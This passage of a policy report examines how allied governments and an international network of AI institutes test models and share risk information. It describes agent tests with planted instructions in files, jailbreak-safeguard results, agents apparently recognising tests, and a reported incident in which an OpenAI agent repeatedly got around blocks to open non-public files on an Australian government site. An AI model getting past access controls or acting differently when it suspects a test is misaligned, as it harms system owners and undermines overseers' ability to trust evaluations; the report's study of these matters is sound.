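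Singapore then ran the prompts in all ten languages, including English, using Moonshot, its open-source testing software. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. The other institutes in this strand did not run the models, and those that graded answers used output from Singapore.

A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether the tested model had refused the request. People at the institute responsible for each language then made the same judgements, following a guide that Singapore had written. When a person and the AI grader disagreed, the person's verdict counted.

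Finally, the institutes compared results. On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% for one and 14% for the other.

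The comparison between graders was probably more useful than the scores. In six of the ten languages, the AI grader disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of answers, and the rate reached 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The disagreements most often arose when the tested model began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one test, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and added legal cautions. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the cautions, but the human grader rejected it.

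Vij and colleagues reported results from a single run in each language, and most languages had few graders, so small differences between languages mean little. The disagreement over grading is harder to dismiss. An institute that relied on the AI grader alone would probably have overestimated how safe these models were in Japanese.

### Testing agents

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Nine members took part, not including the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by Britain on cybersecurity. Like the paper on languages, it appeared in January 2026 but reports work from the previous year.

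The fraud and leakage strand followed much the same steps as the language exercise. It covered nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. The institutes now had to translate software as well as prompts, which was the main difficulty. Each language had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools for the agents to use. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could break, and the agent would fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

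Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and a safe agent would refuse them. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent opened contained a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A safe agent would ignore the instruction. The remaining tasks were innocent but risky. In one, the user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

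One agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the other about 23%. These rates are far below those in the language exercise, and Seah and colleagues cautiously suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. The comparison is weak because the models were different and an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using its tools incorrectly. In English, roughly 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. A pass rate of 23% therefore doesn't mean that the agent did something dangerous in the other 77% of cases.

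The AI graders also did worse. The two used this time disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues note that the network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member.

Some agents also appeared to recognise the test. One applied for an American social security number using an invented identity, and advised the user to treat such "simulations" responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases of apparent awareness in English. These cases weaken the results because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

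Two institutes ran experiments of their own. The French institute rewrote the AI grader's instructions and tried them on a model it hosted itself. The South Korean institute varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks. They gave the models ten attempts at each puzzle and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success most. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools made a significant difference. On the harder benchmark, one model used its entire text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts, yet doubling the allowance barely helped. Uncertainty stopped falling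 after about five attempts, which could help institutes limit the expense of testing.

The Americans made an indirect contribution to this strand, because the testers used the US center's version of the harder benchmark.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Languages | Test material | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in the general-knowledge test | Three benchmarks | Adan and colleagues |
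| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan, with the UK leading on cybersecurity | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the main strand | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language | Vij and colleagues; Adan and colleagues |
| Agents: fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Singapore | One closed and one open model, both unnamed | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Seah and colleagues |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | UK | Two open models, both unnamed | Not a language test | 119 puzzles | Seah and colleagues |

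Adan and colleagues searched for published exercises up to October 2026 and found no later ones. All known joint tests therefore date from the network's first nine months, before it changed its name.

### Which institutes do most of the work?

The exercise reports fit this report's meaning of activity better than budgets and staff numbers do, because they record what each institute did rather than what it is able to do. The table below uses the coding by Adan and colleagues, who estimated the number of authors from each institute from the order of names on the two papers.

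| Institute | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models | Authors, language exercise | Authors, agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0 | Did not take part |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
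| Canada | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Singapore and Britain have done the most. Singapore led a main strand each time, and most of the language tests ran on its software. Its role is easy to overlook because the network's official announcements come largely from London and Washington.

Author counts only roughly indicate effort, and they are a poor measure of an institute's size. Australia has the most names on the agent paper, but it drew on researchers from a national science agency, a university and several private or non-profit groups, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. The coding may also miss unrecorded contributions, especially in the pilot.

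Canada and Kenya have no documented role in running models. Canada is rich, so a lack of money cannot fully explain this, and both countries may have agreed to specialise in language work. Kenya's position is weaker than Canada's in one respect. According to Adan and colleagues, its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no computing resources of its own on the public record. Kenya wrote its ten fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading rules. Adan and colleagues argue that such participation leaves a country dependent on others, because Kenya has no documented right to repeat or continue the tests. That is a fair criticism of a network meant to spread the ability to evaluate AI, although three exercises are not much evidence of a permanent division of labour.

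The institutes' governments also differ in what they can do with a result, so the same finding could support enforcement in the EU but serve only as advice in the United States. The EU has a binding AI law, and its code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the American center, which is housed in the standards agency NIST, to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

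### What the members agree on

The network has spent most of 2026 turning its experience into guidance. In February the members listed eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (UK AISI is the British institute). They agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it;
- describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work;
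- adjust a model's settings to the purpose, which may be to find its best performance or its typical performance;
- check quality throughout, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few researchers would object to any of these, but members left five questions open. They had not settled what evaluators with limited money and time should do first, how much information to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system, such as an agent with its tools, instead of the model alone. They also had not agreed on whether an evaluation should use a risk model, which explains how the ability being tested could lead to real harm.

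Three members have since published their own answers to some of these questions, the AI Security Institute reported in July. Canada's institute favours maximum transparency but would withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. Singapore's institute explains how to build realistic tests for complete systems. The other members have not adopted these views.

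The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. Its advice is much more specific than the February list. It is for third-party evaluators, who work outside the company that made the model, and it covers tests that software or another AI model can grade.

First, evaluators should not tune a test on the questions they use for the final score. They typically adjust prompts and settings to draw out a model's abilities, and if they do this on the final questions, the score will overstate those abilities. As a starting point, the members recommend exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping 20–30% unseen until the end.

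Second, evaluators who use an AI grader should check its grades against human judgements on a representative sample. In the earlier joint exercises, disagreement between the two was as high as 41%.

Third, evaluators should record the model's full inputs and outputs, its version, the company that served it, and the exact version of the testing code. Without these records, another institute could not tell whether a different result came from a different model or a different set-up.

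This is useful technical advice, and it is more precise than anything on AI safety that governments have agreed at the global level. But it only makes recommendations, and its scope is narrow. The members left out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, the interpretation of results, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. Those studies are among the best evidence on whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon. Much of the network's own joint testing also falls outside its guidance, because the language exercise tested safeguards and the later one tested agents.

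The document may also need frequent revision. It cites British research in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks, whereas the two models in the 2025 exercise barely improved with larger budgets. The members plan to work next on guidance with particular attention to agents.

### Did the new name mean a retreat from safety?

The network's name change can look like part of an American move away from AI safety. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the US institute's name. In 2026 NIST also dropped the word from the name of its consortium of outside companies and universities, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described that change as continuing a shift in approach under Trump. When the British government announced the network's new name, it talked about trust, adoption, jobs and growth, and its description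 of the network's purpose did not mention preventing catastrophes.

NIST said more bluntly that the US center would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that its participation was meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". All governments pursue their interests in international bodies, so the first aim may be unusual only in being stated openly. The aim of countering authoritarian influence matters more to the distinction between global and allied cooperation, because it makes shared testing methods part of a contest with other states, presumably including China. It also fits awkwardly with the network's practice of publishing guidance for anyone to use.

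The more charitable explanation is that the members chose a name for what they were already doing. The British government said that the change reflected the network's evolving priorities and would help measurement keep pace with the technology. The record largely supports this explanation. The pilot was meant to clarify best practices. Vij and colleagues and Seah and colleagues both said that test results were not their main focus, and they were describing work done while the network still had "safety" in its title. The network had never set safety limits, so the new name did not mean abandoning any. Names are also an imperfect guide to the work, since NIST's renamed consortium still has a task group on chemical and biological security.

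The charitable explanation is better supported, but it doesn't fully explain the change in the members' work. Under the old name, they tested whether models would help with fraud, violent crime and hacking. Since the name changed, they have published general advice on measurement, which excludes safeguard testing, and no joint tests. The order of work may explain some of this, since a new network might reasonably start with simple tests when it writes guidance. If the agent guidance covers dangerous behaviour, or the members run another joint test on a serious risk, the case that they have retreated will be much weaker.

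The United States has had considerable influence over what the network recommends, although it has had no recorded part in running models since the pilot. The US center hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST said that the February consensus reflected many of the center's own efforts. The July guidance builds mainly on a NIST draft.

### The limits of the network

The network cannot make a company submit a model for testing, delay a release or fix a fault. Its guidance is for evaluators, and developers are not required to follow it. Membership also does not appear to give an institute access to unreleased models. The pilot and the main language tests used models that anyone could download. Early access depends on arrangements between individual institutes and companies.

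The members also have no shared risk thresholds, so a pass rate of 23% has no agreed consequence. They have never agreed how often an agent may assist with fraud, or how good a model may become at hacking, before governments should be concerned. Ministers at the Seoul summit planned to identify thresholds for severe risks, and the network would be a natural place to work on them, but its guidance contains none.

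No member is required to act on a result, however bad. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested but did not say which scored 85.1% and which scored 73.7%, and Seah and colleagues did not name their models at all. Withholding this information makes sense when the aim is to improve methods, and it may make companies less defensive, but a government reading the published reports could not tell which model to worry about.

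On the four properties, the network has low obligation and no delegation. Precision is high in the July guidance and low in the February list. Activity is medium because the three exercises took real technical work by several governments, but the last was published in July 2025. Any warnings members have given each other about specific dangerous models have gone through other channels, most of them bilateral.

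## What do allies tell each other about dangerous models and incidents?

Allied governments have agreed to share information about AI risks, but mostly about testing methods and general trends. None of the agreements described below requires one ally to tell another that a particular model is dangerous or that an AI has broken into a computer system. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, Australia heard about it from OpenAI almost three months later, and the public record shows no warning from an ally.

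### Why the information is sensitive

A test result can help an attacker. If an institute finds that a model can break into a common piece of software, its report reveals a weakness that the software's owners now have very little time to repair. Attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about ten hours, according to Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, quoted in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Results about biological or chemical weapons are also sensitive because a detailed report could show a would-be attacker which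 model to use and what to ask it.

Test results can also contain trade secrets. An institute that examines an unreleased model learns what a company's next product can do and sometimes how its safeguards work. American officials already worry about Chinese companies copying American models. On 8 September 2026, the NSA joined the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency in warning of "industrial-scale" distillation, the training of a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Distillation doesn't require a leaked test report, but concern about copying probably makes them more cautious about who gets early access to a model.

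The Five Eyes intelligence partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States grew out of a British–American agreement of 1946. Its agencies already have cleared staff, secure networks and common rules for handling documents, so they could exchange a classified test result without negotiating anything new. The United States also has agreements with Japan, South Korea and the EU on protecting classified information, though those relationships are less close.

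Existing ties also allow joint work on sensitive technology. In 2024 the defence research agencies of Britain, the United States and Canada agreed to develop and test AI and cybersecurity tools together, according to Computer Weekly's *UK, US and Canada to collaborate on AI and cyber security*. They were already running a project to train AI to defend military networks autonomously.

These arrangements protect secrets that a government has chosen to share, but they don't require it to share any. Intelligence agencies also normally expect a recipient to ask before passing information on, so Britain could receive an American finding about a model and be unable to give it to Japan without American permission. Much of what governments know about unreleased models comes from companies, which may have shared it on condition that governments don't pass it on.

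### What the bilateral agreements cover

The partnership between the American and British institutes is the oldest. Under a memorandum their governments signed in April 2024, the institutes planned to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published the results. These tests are probably still the clearest public examples of two allies examining the same unreleased model.

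Britain and Canada signed their first agreement on AI safety in May 2024. They planned to share testing expertise and computing resources and to second staff to each other, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. In July 2025 Canada's institute put C$1 million into the Alignment Project, a British-led fund of about C$29 million for research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada partners with United Kingdom* (2025).

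The two countries renewed the partnership in October 2026, in a statement that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. It covers three areas of work:

- **Standards.** They will develop compatible AI security standards and identify priorities for common international ones.
- **Information.** They will improve how they share information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", and compare lessons on making their own societies more resilient.
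- **Technical cooperation.** They will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The line about Five Eyes channels is the most useful part. It suggests that the institutes expect findings too sensitive for ordinary email, and it links their work to a system that can carry them. Other parts suggest slow progress, since the two governments had planned secondments in 2024 but were still only exploring staff exchanges more than two years later.

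Australia has similar agreements with Britain and Canada. *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, from Britain's technology department (DSIT), says the British and Australian institutes will share information on frontier capabilities, including how attackers and defenders could use them in cyberspace, along with research findings and testing practice, under a memorandum signed in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) lists these as things the two sides "aim to" do. Australia's memorandum with Canada covers exchanges on AI technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations, and joint research on reducing the risks of advanced systems, according to the Australian Government.

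The agreements with other partners focus more on methods. Britain and Singapore agreed in November 2024 to cooperate on research and work towards shared standards and guidance. That month Singapore also signed an arrangement with the EU's AI Office that covers information exchange, joint testing, benchmarks and standards. The AI Office had started a dialogue with the American institute in April 2024 about benchmarks, risks and technological trends. In October 2025 the United States signed broad technology deals with Japan and South Korea that include joint work by the American center and each country's institute on measurement, standards and the most capable models.

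All of these agreements score low on obligation, because the parties only state intentions and can't take each other to court. Their precision varies, since they name their subjects fairly clearly but don't say what finding would require a warning, who should receive it or how quickly. A more precise agreement might require an institute to alert its partner within three days of finding that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Governments already have rules of this kind for nuclear accidents and infectious diseases.

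### Testing models before release

The British institute has more to share than most because it tests many of the leading American models before their public release. Britain has no law that compels developers to hand over models. The institute relies on voluntary agreements with the major companies to receive models before deployment and assess their capabilities and risks, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Companies can withdraw at any time, and the American government can ask them to hold back.

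In spring 2026 the arrangement was working well enough to attract other governments. The institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, then said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners for Britain in a field the United States and China dominate.

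The arrangement came under strain on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it, although American organisations had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

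Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said Washington wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

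The request set an order of testing rather than a permanent ban, and a country might understandably want to repair its own systems first when a model is good at finding flaws. An American review followed by a British one, both before release, would also fit the official's claim about past policy, because Britain did test Astra in time. But the order matters if the American review takes long. On 22 September, around the time of the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If British testers had to wait until after that date, they could not find faults before the public had the models.

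The US government had already been stricter than this. Business Standard reported that earlier in 2026 it had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, with no exception for allies.

The dispute eased in October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the American government. He did not name the other models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. According to The Indian Express, he also acknowledged that a country using another's technology cannot count on any such arrangement to last. Britain then promised the institute another £120 million, which will pay for more testing but does not guarantee access to models.

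The published documents show that the institute shares methods more readily than findings. DSIT says it shares best practice through NAAIMES and its bilateral partnerships. The institute also publishes some of its results, which any government, including China's, can read. The agreements described above don't require it to give an ally its findings on an unreleased model, and its arrangements with companies probably limit what it may disclose. British officials have probably warned a close ally privately about a model at some point, but outsiders have no way to check.

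Early access is one of the deepest parts of the allied layer, and nothing in the global layer lets foreign officials examine a model before its release. It is also one of the least secure parts, because it depends on an informal understanding between Britain, a few companies and Washington. In September, one request from the White House put that access in doubt.

### What the cyber agencies say together

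The allies' cybersecurity agencies have cooperated for longer than the AI institutes have, and regularly publish joint advice. In November 2023 British and American agencies led the writing of the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. These countries included the Five Eyes, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but also Chile and Nigeria, so the group was slightly broader than the allied layer. The guidelines apply the principle of "secure by design", which means building security into a product from the start instead of adding it after something goes wrong.

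The guidelines cover four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. For each stage, the agencies recommend practical steps, such as protecting the model from theft and planning for incidents before release. They also encourage developers to share what they learn with others who face the same threats. The guidelines are voluntary advice for organisations that build or run AI systems, and they don't require governments to inform each other.

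In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies told business leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that frontier models would transform attack and defence within months. They listed five actions: reduce the number of systems exposed to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for incidents. They said that none of these was new. The statement matters mostly because of who signed it, since an unprepared company would now find it harder to claim it had not been warned.

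The agencies also described their partnership as "deep and transparent" in sharing information about cyber threats. Given their history, this may well be true, but the evidence is secret. Their public output reveals more about what they tell companies than about what they tell each other. It includes joint guidance on using AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's electronic intelligence agency, recommended in July.

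Some information about dangerous capabilities reaches these governments directly from companies. In April 2026, OpenAI briefed American agencies and Five Eyes allies on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built for cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI chose whom to brief and what to tell them. That works when a company wants to show a new product, but there is less reason to rely on it when something has gone wrong.

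### Who told whom about the Medicare breach?

The June statement is dated 22 June. Four days earlier, on 18 June in the United States and 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI research team had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines. The agent was repeatedly blocked, but it got around the blocks and opened both public and non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. The agent also reached three other Australian government systems in June.

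OpenAI itself did not notice until August, when it reviewed earlier training and testing after another incident. The table below gives the rest of the sequence in Australian time. Its main source is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that an Australian minister presented to parliament on 23 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting, covers the company's side. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* covers the diplomacy around the disclosure.

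| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | Information Age |
| Early September | Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles meets Sam Altman, who does not mention the breach | Bot Mutiny |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Information Age |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email during a daily check | Information Age |
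| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, informs ASD and takes the site offline | Information Age |
| 16 September | ASD contacts OpenAI's Australian team | Information Age |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator learn of the breach | Information Age |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raises the breach in his speech to the UN General Assembly | The Straits Times |

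Sources disagree about when Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details. Bot Mutiny, following the Guardian, gives the date as 22 September, but Information Age reports several discussions between the two on 19 September. Information Age's later account is probably more reliable because it is based on the government's own messages, and 22 September was the date set for a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco.

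Most of the delay happened inside OpenAI. Nearly eight weeks passed before it recorded the breach, and another 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. OpenAI has since said that it wanted to finish investigating first, but should have shared its early findings sooner. The Australian government then took nine days to inform its own AI Safety Institute. When a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had contacted the institute, the agency's security chief said it had not, because his team had focused on confirming and fixing the problem.

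No source shows that any allied or global channel carried a warning. The messages Information Age describes up to 19 September were among Australian officials or between them and OpenAI. No public evidence shows that OpenAI told the American center or the British institute during the weeks when it knew and Australia did not. Canada's AI minister held a meeting of like-minded ministers on AI safety on 18 September, the day before Australia's institute heard about a breach in its country.

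The silence is weaker evidence than it looks, since ASD would be unlikely to describe its exchanges with the NSA in papers meant for parliament. The agency knew from 15 September and may have told its partners that week. No government is known to have had the information before then, so even a perfect intelligence channel would not have helped unless OpenAI had told another government. The agreement between the British and Australian institutes, signed less than four weeks before the breach, had the same problem, because an institute cannot pass on information that neither a company nor its own government has given it.

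Other governments would have cared more about how the agent behaved than about what it took, since they run similar websites that OpenAI's agents could also reach. Services Australia rated the breach as low impact, and Albanese later called it minor as far as personal privacy was concerned. That is a fair judgement on the data alone, and one could argue from it that the breach was too small for an international alert. But a rating based on what the agent took from one site doesn't cover the behaviour that would have concerned other governments.

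There was no global incident-reporting procedure to bypass. The UN's scientific panel and Dialogue don't receive incident reports, and a possible channel between Washington and Beijing would not include Australia. Albanese used the UN as a place to give a speech. On 21 September, before the public knew about the breach, Australia had also joined more than twenty other countries in backing the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The breach strengthened Australia's case for backing the call, but the call gave Australia no new information.

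A break-in at Hugging Face in July led OpenAI to review its records. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The May observation came about three weeks before the Medicare breach. Nobody has shown that the same fault caused both, but a prompt report to any government with good links to its allies might have alerted several of them. The Next Web also notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

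Australia has responded mainly by seeking information directly from companies. A parliamentary committee recommended in October that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). It also called for independent experts inside the leading companies to report incidents. If Australia adopted this advice, it would depend less on what Washington or London chose to share.

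On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and it plans to create a new AI safety regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also recommended looking at legal protection for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*). Protection matters because a company that fears a penalty has a reason to delay reporting until its lawyers are comfortable.

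These proposals would warn the Australian government earlier, but the other allies would benefit only if it passed the reports on. Britain and Canada have at least said which channels they would use to send each other sensitive reports. Australia belongs to the same Five Eyes network, but its government has not named such a channel in what it has published about its agreements with the two countries.

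## Which allied rules bind governments or companies?

Of the instruments that allied governments share, only the European Union's AI Act lets a regulator fine a frontier developer. It requires companies to report incidents involving the most advanced models. Australia is still considering whether to make companies report AI incidents. The other shared instruments are voluntary, except for a Council of Europe treaty that has too few ratifications to take effect.

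### Principles and a code of conduct

The OECD AI Principles are the oldest and weakest of these instruments. The OECD's members, mostly rich democracies, adopted them with a few other governments in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. They set out five values for people who build or use AI, including transparency, safety and accountability, and make five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research. The 2024 revision added to the safety principle that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that could cause undue harm. OECD recommendations carry political weight but create no legal duty, and the principles are too general to tell exactly when a company has broken one.

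The Principles have mostly influenced the wording of other texts. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. The AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty define an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD.

The G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan began in 2023, is more specific. Its code of conduct lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. It calls for developers to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to watch for misuse afterwards. It also calls for them to publish what a model can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect the model from theft. Like the companies' promises at Seoul, the code is voluntary, and each developer judges its own conduct.

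The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations apply the code (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). The OECD developed a reporting framework and launched it on 7 February 2025 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). A company fills in an online questionnaire about how it identifies and reduces risks, secures its systems and handles incidents. It answers in prose and receives no score. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the company's name and invites the company to update them every year.

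Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the number had reached 24 by late 2025, according to UDLAP, a Mexican university. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that pledged to take part at the start. The OECD doesn't certify the answers. CADE reports that being on the OECD's list is not an endorsement, and the OECD warns that taking part doesn't establish compliance with any other framework. A company could describe an excellent safety process that its staff ignore, and readers would probably find out only from a leak or an accident.

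A published report still gives journalists, customers and regulators a specific statement to hold a company to. Comparing companies is harder because the format is flexible. If one company describes its testing in detail and another describes its testing committee, a reader can't tell which tests more. UDLAP considers this flexibility one of the framework's greatest assets but also a limitation.

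The OECD (2026) launched a revised version on 2 June 2026. It is simpler to complete, which the OECD expects to help small and medium-sized firms in particular. Companies that only use AI can report too. This may well increase the number of reports, but many reports from small firms would reveal less about frontier risks than one thorough report from a leading developer.

Governments outside the G7 can support the Hiroshima AI Process through its Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. Members endorse the process but take on no duty to test models or report anything. Japan wants to include more developing countries, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026).

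At that May 2026 meeting, ministers also planned work closer to frontier safety. The G7 will start discussions that include the OECD and members of NAAIMES. Ministers agreed to keep working towards a mutual understanding of how to assess AI risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological capabilities, according to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*. This is less ambitious than ministers' plan in Seoul two years earlier to set shared risk thresholds, but a smaller group may be more likely to finish the work.

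### What G7 leaders agreed at Evian

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, days after President Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. Their economic statement, *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable and resilient growth* (2026), has one paragraph on frontier AI. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, including in the financial sector. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing "as appropriate" and identify best practices, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other more. The statement, which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported, creates no duty for any developer.

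The G7 Research Group, which tracks what leaders promise, counted 21 commitments in this statement and 182 in the summit's nine documents. In those totals, a request for further discussion could count as much as a promise to spend money.

The more consequential idea at Evian was a "trusted partners" scheme. It would have given chosen countries or companies access to restricted American models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The leaders discussed the scheme but did not agree on it. A working version might have spared Britain the September dispute over when its institute could test new American models.

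President Emmanuel Macron, the host, said that regulation had become "imperative" and criticised the American restrictions, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, warned against depending on a few AI suppliers. The disagreement at Evian was therefore partly about access. Several of Washington's allies worry about being cut off from the models as well as about the models' dangers.

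### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Most of its duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government must "adopt or maintain measures" on matters such as discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by an AI system (Council of Europe, 2024).

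Article 16 deals most directly with AI safety. It requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to these values. Where appropriate, the measures must include testing a system before its first use and after significant changes. Governments must also assess whether any uses of AI need a ban or moratorium.

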